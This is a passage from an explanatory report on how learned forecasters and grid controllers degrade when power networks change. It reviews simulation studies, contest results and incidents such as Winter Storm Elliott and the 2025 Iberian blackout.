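Forecasts can also affect the data through prices. If a forecast of net load is too high, the operator may start more plants than it needs. The surplus lowers the real-time price, so batteries charge and flexible customers use more, which pushes net load up towards the forecast. A forecast that is too low raises the price, which pushes net load down towards the forecast. Either way, the recorded error is smaller than the model's original error, and drift may go unnoticed while the batteries absorb the difference. Once the batteries are full or empty, they can no longer do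 so, and the whole error reaches the grid.

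## How well do learned controllers cope when the network changes?

Most evidence on how learned controllers cope with network changes comes from simulation, because so few of them run real equipment. Demand forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against actual demand on a working grid an hour or a day later. To test a controller, researchers train a policy on one version of a simulated network, freeze it, change the network and measure how it performs. In some of these tests the policy copes with every outage that was absent from its training, while in others it does worse than no controller at all.

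### Grid control as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process. The state *s* describes the grid at one moment, for example its voltages, loads and switch positions. The action *a* is what the controller does, such as changing a generator's voltage set point. The transition p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. In a grid, this probability depends on the physics of the network, the weather and customers' behaviour. The reward *r* is a number that scores the result.

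"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, such as how long a line has been overloaded. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, give a simple reward for voltage control. They measure voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% too high:

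| Voltages after the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| All between 0.95 and 1.05 | Positive |
| At least one outside that band, but all between 0.8 and 1.2 | Negative |
| Anything worse, or no valid solution for the power flows | Large penalty |

Each training episode starts from some grid condition and ends when every voltage is in the band or the policy has used up its attempts. The episode's score is the average reward per attempt, which favours quick corrections. For example, if a successful attempt gained 400 points and a failed attempt lost 100 (invented values), a policy that succeeded on its first attempt would score 400, and one that succeeded on its second would score 150. The reward is the same everywhere inside the band, so a voltage of 0.96 scores as well as a voltage of 1.00.

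### Which part of the process a change disturbs

A forecasting model has only inputs and an output, so covariate shift and concept drift describe what can change. A controller has more parts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of control into five factors, where *o* is the observation that the controller receives:

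p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states. After that, each state follows from the transition before it. The taxonomy covers reinforcement learning in general, but it applies to a grid quite naturally:

| Part | Factor | Example of a change in a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s₀) | Demand grows, so the controller starts from more heavily loaded conditions |
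| Observation | p(o \| s) | A voltage sensor drifts, or its readings arrive late |
| Policy implementation | p(a \| s, o) | Engineers move the policy to hardware with lower numerical precision |
| Transition | p(s′ \| s, a) | A new line changes what the same set point does to nearby voltages |
| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | The operator narrows the permitted voltage band |

One cause can change several parts of the control problem. Rooftop solar, for example, changes the net load at the start of an episode and, if the episode lasts a day, how net load varies from hour to hour.

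A shift in this sense requires a change in the rule that produces the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at each step. The scene keeps changing, but a shift occurs only if the obstacles start to move differently. Likewise, a load that rises every morning as it did in training is not a shift, and ordinary seasons don't count as drift for the same reason.

The taxonomy also classifies changes by whether they happen between training and use, while the controller is still learning, or at both times. A frozen controller faces the first kind when its grid gains a line after training. Most grid experiments test frozen policies.

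Robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to another, so each kind needs to be considered separately. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues compare, a policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its score when random noise disturbed its observations, and 34% when noise of the same nominal size disturbed its actions, though equal noise may not be an equally severe test in the two cases. For a simulated robot hand, one training method lost about 30% of its success rate when the colours of the scene changed a lot and 81% when the camera moved a lot. Another method lost 64% and 43% respectively, so the first method coped better with the colour change and the second with the camera movement. These results are for simulated robots, not grid controllers, but a claim that a grid controller is "robust" should also specify the kind of change.

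Two changes can also mask each other. Suppose demand in one area grows by 5% while a faulty meter begins to read 5% low. The recorded loads stay almost the same, although the lines carry more power.

### The ISO New England tests

Shi and colleagues, from New Mexico State University and ISO New England, set out to answer the questions a system operator would ask before using a learned voltage controller, including whether errors in the network model would make the controller perform poorly. Every such model contains errors, particularly in line impedance, the opposition to alternating current that determines how much the voltage changes along a line.

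The team trained policies on models with wrong line impedances and tested them on accurate ones. One model had an 8% error on a single line, another had a 20% error on a single line, and a third had a random error of up to 20% in either direction on every line. For comparison, the team also trained policies on the exact model. The experiment used 10,000 training and 5,000 test episodes, with a different random seed in each of five folds. It ran on two standard test networks with 14 and 200 buses, not on New England's own network.

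On the 200-bus network, policies trained on the wrong models still performed almost as well as possible and typically corrected the voltages in a single step. When the reward also included energy losses, wrong impedances affected how well the policies reduced those losses, but the policies still controlled the voltages well.

The width of the voltage band probably explains much of this. Suppose a bus is at 0.93 and the policy makes an adjustment meant to raise it to 1.00. If the adjustment has only 80% of the effect it had in training, the voltage rises by 0.056 instead of 0.07 and reaches 0.986, which is still well inside the band. If it were outside, the policy would receive the new voltages and could adjust the voltage again. Minimising losses has no such margin, because any departure from the best settings wastes some energy.

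An impedance error of 20% is more like a mistake in the records than the effect of adding a line. Adding a second identical line in parallel with an existing one halves the impedance between their ends. If one of the two then fails, the impedance doubles.

The outage tests come closer to such changes. The team used a different learning algorithm for these, soft actor-critic, which encourages a policy to try varied actions during training. They trained and tested policies on the 200-bus network with outages among the ten most heavily loaded lines. For New England, they started from the operator's production model of about 21,000 buses and merged buses separated only by breakers, which left about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches (lines and transformers).

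A policy trained on 20 selected outages of this model, some of one element and some of two, was then tested on 10 other outages. It cleared the voltage violations in one step in every new case across 5,000 test scenarios. This is good evidence that a policy can learn something general about voltage on one network instead of memorising a response to each outage.

The 10 cases are also a small sample of the possible outages. A model with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single-branch outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs. Many of these hardly affect voltage, but a random sample would still have been more informative than 10 cases that the team picked for variety and difficulty. In the earlier test with 20 outages, some scenarios needed no control because disconnecting the line had already removed the violation. The number of passed scenarios is therefore stronger evidence when more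 of them were hard.

Another test examined whether a policy could do its job with fewer adjustments. The 200-bus network had 17 transformers with adjustable tap settings, and each change wears the equipment. With no incentive to limit changes, one policy adjusted all 17 transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases and 16 in most of the others. A bonus for each transformer left alone reduced this a lot, but not equally for all policies. With the same bonus, one policy usually adjusted six transformers or fewer while another adjusted 11 in 7,259 cases, so policies that pass the same voltage test can use the equipment quite differently.

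### What the New England tests leave open

Shi and colleagues varied loads and generation with a sampling method that covers their ranges evenly, but they did not train a policy on today's demand and test it on demand several years later. At 3% growth a year, load would be 16% higher after five years, and a generator that once had spare capacity to support voltage might be at its limit. A policy that had learned to rely on that generator would then need to act differently. The tests also did not add new plants, and Shi and colleagues leave very high shares of renewable energy to future work.

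The tests also did not cover long sequences. An episode ends as soon as the voltages are in the band, so a policy that succeeds in one step is never tested on the later effects of its action. On a working grid, each new problem starts from the settings left by the last correction. For example, if a correction at noon pushes a generator to its limit, that generator cannot provide more support in the evening.

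Later work has begun to fill another gap, the effect of wrong measurements. Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, trained policies to adjust generators and reconnect lines in a simulated network of 36 substations. They froze the policies and ran them through matching scenarios with three versions of the load data: an uncorrected forecast, a forecast corrected with noisy measurements, and the true load. Since only the data differed, any difference in performance came from what the policies observed, which is the observation part of the taxonomy.

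Correction increased the total reward and brought it closer to what the policies achieved with the true load. The benefit was larger when the load was more uncertain than in training. So a policy can do worse on an unchanged network because its inputs have deteriorated, and retraining it on the network would not address the cause. The simulator used a simplified power-flow model without voltages or reactive power, so the result applies to line loading and not to the kind of control that Shi and colleagues tested.

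### Battery control on rewired networks

Local distribution networks change topology often, as crews switch sections to restore supply or relieve a line. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether battery controllers could cope with such changes. The controllers set how fast each battery charged or discharged in each 15-minute period of a day, a sequence of 96 linked decisions. The reward combined savings on electricity with a penalty for voltages outside their limits. The tests used a 34-bus network with five batteries and a 69-bus network with nine larger ones.

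The team compared an ordinary neural network with three graph neural networks. An ordinary network receives all readings as one list in a fixed order. The list has 46 entries for the smaller grid and 89 for the larger, so a policy trained on one grid cannot run on the other. The ordinary network also has no input that describes which buses are connected.

A graph neural network receives a few readings for each bus and a map of the connections. Each layer updates the numbers for a bus by combining them with those of its neighbours, using the same learned weights at every bus. If a crew moves a branch, engineers can update the map, and the old weights then combine readings from the new neighbours. There is therefore good reason to expect graph networks to carry over better, provided the map is up to date. The map in this experiment recorded only whether two buses were connected, so it would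 not show a change in a line's impedance.

The three designs differ in how they combine neighbours. GCN takes a fixed weighted average, TAGConv also includes buses several connections away, and GAT learns how much attention to give each neighbour. On the networks they trained on, the results were:

| Policy | Accuracy, 34 buses | Accuracy, 69 buses | Average voltage violations, 69 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
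| Ordinary network | 76.3% | 54.6% | 77 |
| GCN | 69.5% | 59.3% | 54 |
| TAGConv | 72.6% | 55.5% | 33 |
| GAT | 75.5% | 52.7% | 151 |

"Accuracy" here is the money a policy saved as a percentage of the savings from an optimisation that knows the whole day's prices and loads in advance, not the percentage of decisions that were correct. On the smaller network, the ordinary policy saved $198 on average, compared with $260 for the optimum. Even an excellent controller would score below 100%, because no real controller knows the future. The learned policies are attractive because they ran in less than 0.3 seconds, while the optimisation took 20 seconds on the smaller network and 144 on the larger.

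Gao and colleagues then rewired each network in six ways. In two versions they moved one connection within a branch, in two they moved two connections, and in two they attached a whole branch elsewhere. Without retraining, average accuracy mostly stayed near 75% on the smaller network and 55% on the larger.

The graph neural networks gained little economic advantage from having a map of the grid. On the larger grid, GCN saved 9.9% more than the ordinary neural network before rewiring and 9.3% more on average across the original and rewired versions. TAGConv's advantage was 2.5% before rewiring and 1.7% on average across all versions. Both advantages shrank, whereas they should have grown after rewiring if the map protected savings. TAGConv's accuracy fell to about 55% on two rewired versions of the smaller grid. Gao and colleagues list among their main findings that the graph networks showed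 no consistent advantage under reconfiguration.

The evidence for graph neural networks is stronger on voltage. In every rewired version of the larger grid, their voltage violations were smaller on average than those of the ordinary neural network. However, a smaller average can hide a larger number of violations. On the original grid, GAT's violations were also smaller on average than the ordinary network's, but it had almost twice as many. One of GAT's five training runs failed to converge, which lowered its average savings and may also explain the extra violations.

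Graph networks can accept a different grid as input, but the graph policies performed much worse on the network they weren't trained on. Policies trained on the 69-bus network reached about 50% accuracy on the 34-bus network, except for TAGConv, whose decisions made electricity more expensive than with no battery control. Policies trained on 34 buses reached about 30% accuracy on 69 buses. Voltage violations increased in both directions.

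### Agents that switch lines

The largest body of work on learned control of transmission grids comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that the French operator RTE launched in 2019. Entrants submit an agent, a program that observes a simulated grid and acts on it every five minutes. The agent can switch lines or split a substation, connecting some of the lines to one busbar and the rest to another to reroute power. In later contests, it can also adjust generators. If a line stays overloaded too long, the simulator disconnects it, and the run ends when any load or generator loses its connection.

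Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the contests became harder. The first used a 14-bus network. In 2020 the organisers moved to 36 substations with planned maintenance and roughly 65,000 possible actions, and later that year they added an opponent that attacked lines. A separate 2020 track tested adaptability on a 118-bus network, with the renewable share raised from 10% to 30%. In 2022 the share was 40%, and fossil fuels supplied less than 3%.

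These contests show that people can build agents for grids with a lot of wind and solar power. They do not test how an agent built for a 10% renewable share would perform at 40%, because they rank agents against each other rather than comparing one agent's performance at different shares. Measuring drift would require testing the same agent, without retraining, at different renewable shares, with demand and topology held constant.

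Most of the successful agents also simulated actions before taking them, rather than relying on the learned policy alone. The winner of both tracks in late 2020 used a neural network to propose likely actions, then chose among them by the simulated line loads. Of the two winners in 2019, one simulated its choices before acting and the other did not. If engineers keep the simulator up to date, this check can stop an outdated policy's bad actions before they reach the grid, but it cannot find a good action that the policy failed to propose.

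Some of the best entries hardly depended on learning. The runner-up in the adaptability track simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions. In 2022 the second-placed team combined a search through a reduced list of actions with optimisation, and could not improve on this with reinforcement learning. The third-placed agent had no learned part. Van der Sar and colleagues take the 2022 runner-up's experience as a sign of how hard the problem is. It also means that survival in a contest is weak evidence of how durable learned policies are, since much of the success may come from simulation.

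A shortlist of actions can go out of date. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, point out that the winning agent of 2023 could not run on another network without a completely new action list, which takes a lot of computing to produce. Adding a substation to the same grid would cause a smaller version of this problem, because the old list would contain no actions for it.

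One method replaces most of the simulation with a graph neural network that predicts the highest line loading after each action. On a 36-substation network, it obtained 94.6% of the reward of an agent that simulated every option, and took 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184. But the predictor learned from simulations of a particular network, and its developers froze it before training the policy. After a change to the grid, the policy and the predictor that screens its actions could both be wrong in the same direction.

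Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report an agent that plans by searching through sequences of simulated actions. It survived 98.43% of a 28-day run on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The test scenarios were new to the agent but came from the same 14-bus network and dataset as its training scenarios. The test can therefore show whether the agent memorised its training scenarios, but not whether it can handle a changed grid.

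Another result shows how tests on a fixed network and on a changed one could favour different designs. In one comparison, agents that received only line loads survived slightly longer than agents with full measurements, at 7,340 steps against 7,287. Information about topology may distract an agent when the network is fixed. Once the topology changes, the same line loads can require different switching, and an agent without that information can tell the two situations apart only by using its simulator.

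### Missed alarms in security classifiers

A learned security classifier predicts whether the present grid state would survive an N-1 contingency. Engineers train it on many grid states that the conventional security assessment has labeled secure or insecure. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new state is insecure and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold results in fewer missed alarms but more false alarms. Engineers choose the threshold using past data, so the balance between missed and false alarms holds only while the grid resembles those data.

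A change in topology can cause many missed alarms at once. In the earlier example of three identical lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, any transfer up to 1,000 MW is secure. Suppose that transfers in normal operation are spread evenly between 200 and 1,200 MW, and that a classifier has learned the 1,000 MW boundary perfectly, using only the size of the transfer.

When one line is out for maintenance, the true security limit drops to 500 MW. If transfers are spread evenly between 200 and 1,000 MW during the work, 62.5% of those hours are insecure, and the classifier flags none of them. If maintenance takes up 5% of the year, the classifier's overall accuracy is still 96.9%, although it misses 14% of the year's insecure hours.

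A change in the generation mix can also move the boundary between secure and insecure states. Suppose a grid counts as secure if frequency falls by no more than 0.2 Hz per second after the loss of a power station. By the swing equation, a 50 Hz grid whose machines store 150 GW·s of energy can lose 1.2 GW within that limit. At 100 GW·s it can lose only 0.8 GW. A classifier trained at 150 GW·s, without stored energy as an input, would then wrongly label every loss between 0.8 and 1.2 GW as secure. New plants in other places can also reverse the usual direction of power flow and produce states that were rare in training.

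Line status and stored energy are essential inputs, but they help only if the training data include enough states with lines out and few machines running. How often a real classifier would miss alarms depends on how close to the boundary its grid operates. A single accuracy score does not show this, so engineers need to measure the miss rate separately for each important topology and range of generation.

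### Why some controllers cope and others fail

The experiments with frozen policies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they tested very different changes:

| Test | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 200 buses | Line impedances wrong by up to 20% | Voltage control almost as good as possible |
| Shi and colleagues, New England | Unseen outages of one or two elements | Violations cleared in one step |
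| Gao and colleagues, same network | One or two connections, or a branch, moved | Savings mostly similar; one design fell from 73% to about 55% |
| Gao and colleagues, other network | Different buses, loads and batteries | Accuracy of about 30% to 50%; one policy lost money |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong load data on the same network | Lower reward, partly recovered by correcting the data |

The size of the change explains the contrast between the extremes. A New England outage removes only one or two of 3,400 branches, so most actions still do roughly what they did in training. Moving from 34 to 69 buses changes the batteries' locations and sizes, and how each one affects nearby voltages.

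However, the number of altered lines is only a rough guide to how much a controller's performance will fall. On the smaller distribution network, TAGConv's performance fell more when two connections moved within a branch than when a whole branch moved. Gao and colleagues suggest that two nearby changes disrupt the wider neighbourhood from which TAGConv gathers information. A better measure would be how much the change alters the effect of each control action, weighted by how often the policy uses that action. Engineers can calculate this from a network model.

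How well a controller copes also depends on its task. A voltage controller can tolerate a fairly large error if the allowed voltage band is wide and it gets a second attempt. A battery controller has to divide a limited store of energy over a whole day, so a wrong discharge in the morning also leaves less energy for the evening.

Finally, the two scores differ in how sensitive they are to small declines in performance. Gao and colleagues measure savings on a continuous scale, so even a slightly worse decision reduces the score. The voltage reward changes only when a voltage crosses a limit. If growing load means that a policy corrects a voltage to 0.96 instead of 1.00, its score stays perfect even though four-fifths of the margin to the lower limit is gone.

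## How does an out-of-date model become an operational risk?

A learned model's mistakes rarely reach customers directly. Operators check its output, market software redispatches plants every few minutes, fixed limits rule out extreme actions, and relays disconnect equipment in danger. An outdated model becomes an operational risk when its error is too large or happens too fast for these protections to contain, or when another problem has already exhausted them.

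### A forecast that leaves reserve short

Suppose engineers last trained a load forecaster before a wave of data centres and heat pumps connected, and its forecast for tomorrow morning is too low. Several protections stand between that error and a blackout:

| Stage | What normally stops the error | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | The operator compares several forecasts and starts extra plants | All the forecasts are too low for the same reason |
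| Real time | The dispatch program raises the output of running plants | Those plants are at full output, or the lines from them are full |
| Minutes later | Reserve covers the rest | The error exceeds the reserve, or a generator fails in the same hour |
| Reserve exhausted | Neighbouring grids send power | The neighbours are short too |
| Emergency | The operator asks customers to use less, then cuts some off | Demand rises faster than the operator can act |
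| Frequency falling | Relays disconnect blocks of customers automatically | Power stations trip before the relays have shed enough load |

The effect of drift is easiest to calculate for the reserve. Let the error be demand minus forecast, with average *b* (the bias) and standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one exceeds a reserve *R* is

P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((R − b)/σ)

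where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a reserve of 900 MW, the results are:

| Forecaster | Bias | Standard deviation | Chance of shortfall | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 0 | 300 MW | 0.13% | 12 |
| Biased only | 300 MW | 300 MW | 2.3% | 199 |
| More erratic only | 0 | 400 MW | 1.2% | 107 |
| Biased and more erratic | 300 MW | 400 MW | 6.7% | 585 |

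The two faults together cause far more shortfalls than the sum of their separate effects. The hours of shortfall rise about fiftyfold, while the average size of the error rises only from about 240 to 405 MW, or from 1.2% to 2.0% of demand on a 20 GW grid. That increase in average error might look tolerable in a monthly report. To bring the risk back to 0.13%, the operator would need 1,500 MW of reserve.

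A shortfall here means that the reserve has run out, but imports or appeals to customers may still prevent power cuts. However, the calculation leaves out several things that make shortfalls worse. The normal distribution treats very large errors as almost impossible and does not account for when errors occur. A bias caused by heat pumps lasts as long as the cold spell, so many of the 585 hours would come in long runs, and a battery that can cover one bad hour may not be able to cover twelve in a row. The calculation also assumes that all 900 MW is available, although extreme weather disables generators.

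All of this happened during Winter Storm Elliott, which hit the eastern and central United States in December 2022. On the morning of 23 December, PJM's forecast for 8 am the next day was 8.62% too low, according to a presentation by Sotkiewicz. The error exceeded 10 GW. If PJM's daily forecast errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2% (an assumed figure), one this large would occur about once in 300 years. The consultancy ScottMadden found that forecasts for Duke Energy Carolinas were also about 10% too low, and that the errors compounded the failure of gas plants, some of which could not buy fuel over the holiday weekend.

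### Rare, stressed hours

Drift tends to do the most harm in extreme hours because the model has few examples of them and the grid has little spare capacity. Even if engineers refit the model every month, its latest example of severe cold may be five years old. The causes of drift can also grow with the weather. For example, new heat pumps add more load during a cold spell.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, had peak forecasts that were off by 9% during Winter Storm Elliott. Its spokesperson told S&P Global that SPP lacked adequate historical data on extreme wind chill, and that its models may have lowered their forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came. This is close to covariate shift, but a model newly trained on the same history might have made the same mistake.

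Severe cold doesn't always produce a large forecast error. During a January 2024 storm, PJM kept its load forecast error within its 3% threshold and exported power equal to nearly 10% of its own needs (PJM, 2024). That storm differed from Elliott in severity and timing, so the better result does not show whether PJM's models had learned from the earlier storm.

### Models that fail together

Grids share reserve because their errors usually cancel in part. If *n* areas each have a forecast error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

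σ_total = σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

In another example, four areas share a reserve of 900 MW, and each area's forecast error has a standard deviation of 150 MW. If the errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of 300 MW and the reserve runs out for 12 hours a year. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it runs out for about 250 hours. If all four errors are identical, the standard deviation of the total rises to 600 MW and the reserve runs out for 585 hours. That is as many hours as in the drift example, even though no area's forecaster has become less accurate.

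Errors can become correlated if areas buy their model from the same vendor, train on the same years or use the same weather forecast. A vendor's model that leaves out rooftop batteries will be wrong in the same direction wherever batteries spread. Comparing two areas' forecasts is then a weak check, because their agreement may only reflect the same omission. Biases are worse because they add up in full when they have the same sign.

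Errors coincided during Elliott, but that is not evidence that a shared vendor caused them. The cold affected everyone, and an ERCOT executive said that it came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023), the utilities LG&E and KU lost some of their own generation while PJM and the Tennessee Valley Authority faced rising load and unplanned outages. Imports fell, and the utilities could no longer draw on a shared reserve, so they ordered rolling blackouts, their first ever in an energy emergency. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM avoided interruptions through emergency procedures and a public appeal, so in its case the later protections worked.

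### A voltage policy with the wrong sensitivity

A voltage policy depends on how strongly each action changes the voltage. Suppose it switches shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. In training, each reactor lowered the voltage by ŝ, and on the present grid each one lowers it by *s*. If the policy always tries to remove the whole voltage error *e*, the error after its action is

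e_next = (1 − s/ŝ)e

Suppose the policy has learned that each reactor lowers the voltage by ŝ = 2 kV. When the voltage is 10 kV too high, it connects five reactors. If each reactor now lowers the voltage by 3 kV, the voltage ends up 5 kV too low, and later corrections bring it closer to the target. But if each lowers it by 5 kV, the first action leaves the voltage 15 kV too low and the next leaves it 22.5 kV too high. The swings grow whenever the true effect is more than twice the learned one. If measurements are delayed, the swings can grow even below that ratio, because the policy acts again before it receives measurements of its last action's effect.

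The first protection is a limit on how many reactors the policy may switch at once. This slows the swings, but the policy can still make many small moves in the wrong direction. Nearby generators normally counteract the error by adjusting their own reactive power, unless few of them are running or they have reached their limits. An operator can disable the policy if the swings last minutes, but probably not if they last seconds.

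The last protection is the overvoltage relay, which disconnects equipment before high voltage damages it. But if the relay disconnects a plant that was absorbing reactive power, the grid voltage rises further and may trip another plant.

### The RAND simulation

Limits on the size of an action are also central to a simulation in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper published without peer review. The paper adapts an existing game in which some operators choose how much power to generate and others choose how much load to serve. Each operator seeks its own payoff, but all receive a large penalty if supply and demand don't match. At every step, the program picks one operator at random, which then selects an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(T·u(a)), where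 *u* is the payoff. Better actions are therefore more likely, but bad ones remain possible. A higher *T* makes the best action more likely.

The team tested four advantages that AI might give an operator: a wider choice of actions, more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures, and a higher chance of choosing the best action. It gave each advantage to between one and about a dozen operators of each type, and ran every case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

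Total welfare collapsed only when AI-equipped operators had the wider choice of actions. With a few of these operators, welfare rose towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale. As their number grew, welfare rose faster at first, but more runs then fell to a stable level of about −4.5 million. When the team restricted AI-equipped operators to actions close to their current one, welfare settled at about −970,000, well below the best results.

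RAND's popular summary attributes the decline partly to confusion among operators without AI, who struggled to understand the others' moves. The working paper describes no such confusion. An operator who can take any action occasionally makes a large mistake, which operators limited to small steps cannot offset. That limit also keeps their own mistakes small, so they act as a buffer.

This may have little bearing on AI, because the "AI" operators do not learn and differ from the others only in the size of their menu. Runs also fell to the worse level in the team's version of the original game, where every operator had the full menu. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original results, and their model has no line failures or drift. The simulation supports limiting how far a controller can move in one step, but it is not evidence that outdated models destabilise a grid.

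### A security classifier that misses a dangerous state

A missed alarm can go unnoticed for years, whereas a bad forecast or voltage action shows up soon afterwards. In the earlier example of three lines, each limited to 500 MW, the classifier had no data on when a line was out for maintenance, so it missed about 274 insecure hours a year.

Suppose that 800 MW flows over the two remaining lines in one of those hours. The classifier labels the state secure, and neither line is overloaded at 400 MW each. If one line fails, the other has to carry 800 MW, 60% above its limit. The operator then has perhaps minutes to redispatch plants before the line overheats. If that takes too long, a relay disconnects the second line and its flow shifts onto other paths, which may overload in turn.

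The best protection is to find the problem before the first failure. Conventional contingency analysis would do this, and the operator would then reduce the transfer to 500 MW. But if the operator uses the classifier to decide which states deserve a full analysis, the missed state never gets one. The analysis can also be too slow, because such tools often run every five or ten minutes, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that rapid switching can outpace them.

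If each of the two lines fails once a year, at random times, a failure will coincide with a missed alarm only about once in 16 years. A decade without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier works.

### Why operators may miss a slow decline

If the 300 MW bias in the reserve example builds up over two years, it grows by about 3 MW a week, which is far too little to notice among individual errors with a standard deviation of at least 300 MW.

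The risk also grows faster as the decline continues. Halfway through, with a bias of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 350 MW, the reserve runs out for about 140 hours a year. The second half adds about 445 hours to that annual total, so an operator who extrapolated from the first year would underestimate the risk in the second.

Working protections also hide drift. When redispatch or reserve absorbs an error, customers notice nothing, and the only trace may be a higher balancing cost. Operators who routinely add 200 MW to a forecast they distrust are correcting for drift, often without leaving a record that would alert the model's engineers, and the correction is lost when a new operator comes on shift.

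### Virginia, July 2024

In two recent events, equipment did not behave as operators expected. Both show the kind of change that an outdated model would face, although neither was a failure of machine learning.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review* that the line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end, producing six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but nearby data centres still moved about 1,500 MW of load to their backup supplies, a shift the operators had not anticipated.

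Most of this loss of demand came from a control scheme on the customers' side. The scheme counts voltage dips and typically moves the data centre to backup power after three dips within a minute, until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand, as much as a large city uses, disconnected from the grid, and it stayed off for hours. The reconnection controls and the dip counters each worked as designed, but their combined action caused the loss.

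After the sudden loss of load, frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal value, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. A control policy that had learned from older faults to add capacitors after a voltage dip would have raised the voltage further. A security model would also have missed the risk if its training data included the sudden loss of generators but not of loads this large.

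A model trained on the 2024 event could also have gone out of date quickly. PJM reported that on 22 July 2026, after another correctly cleared fault, data centres in the same area dropped about 3,800 MW of load. They disconnected in two waves, the second in response to high voltage caused by the first. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, the official investigation attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Operators had reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but also raised voltages.

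ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces a second after that. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and more plants tripped, as in the relay problem from the voltage example but across two countries. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

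Much of the equipment did not provide the protection that operators might have expected:

- Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their output and did not respond to voltage.
- Some conventional plants did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. A Spanish government committee found that some even produced it, as Balkan Green Energy News reported.
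- Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the limit up to which they had to stay on.
- About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the rest by hand and ran out of time.
- Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had meant it for low frequency. Disconnecting customers can raise voltage further.

The Spanish operator Red Eléctrica (2026) points out that N-1 rules protect against one failure, whereas at least nine incorrect disconnections occurred. It has an interest in this account because the investigation also criticised voltage control. EPRI, in a review paid for by two Spanish power companies, puts more weight on how the grid was run. It found that the voltage was too sensitive to changes in output, cross-border flows and the operators' own actions, on a day when fewer large generators were scheduled to control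 voltage than on any other day that year. EPRI also describes earlier warnings on 22 and 24 April, when voltages in the south-west moved by about 20 kV in less than two minutes.

A learned policy would probably have had the same problem. If engineers had trained it in a simulator where every plant followed the grid code, it would have relied on support that did not come. Retraining it in the same simulator would not have helped, because someone first had to measure how the plants really behaved.

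### Has model drift caused an incident?

NERC does not blame a learned model in its review, and ENTSO-E does not list one among the root causes in its briefing. These findings do not establish what software the operators were using, and EPRI notes that the public reports it reviewed do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how well they worked.

No publicly reported grid incident appears to have been traced to model drift. The forecast errors during Winter Storm Elliott come closest, but published explanations attribute them to unusual weather and too little historical data. Few learned controllers act on transmission grids without human approval, so there have been few opportunities for a clear case to occur.

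Such a case would also be hard to prove. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) points out that even the Iberian investigators could not establish why some generators tripped, because the owners had no fault recordings. To blame drift, investigators would need the exact version of the model and the inputs it received. They could then rerun the day with a version trained on data up to the day before. If the new version avoided the error, drift would be a likely cause. If it made the same error, the model probably could never have handled such a day.

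## How can drift be detected before it does harm?

A model's accuracy usually starts to fall well before customers notice. Engineers can look for signs of this in the model's inputs, its errors and, if the model is a controller, the quality of its actions.

Engineers can detect a change in a model's inputs before they can measure its errors, but the change is only indirect evidence that the model is performing worse. Errors are direct evidence, and engineers can measure a load forecast's error within hours, once meters have recorded the actual load. Control actions are harder to score because the operator can measure the voltage after a policy switches a capacitor bank, but not the voltage that a different action would have produced.

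### Changes in the inputs

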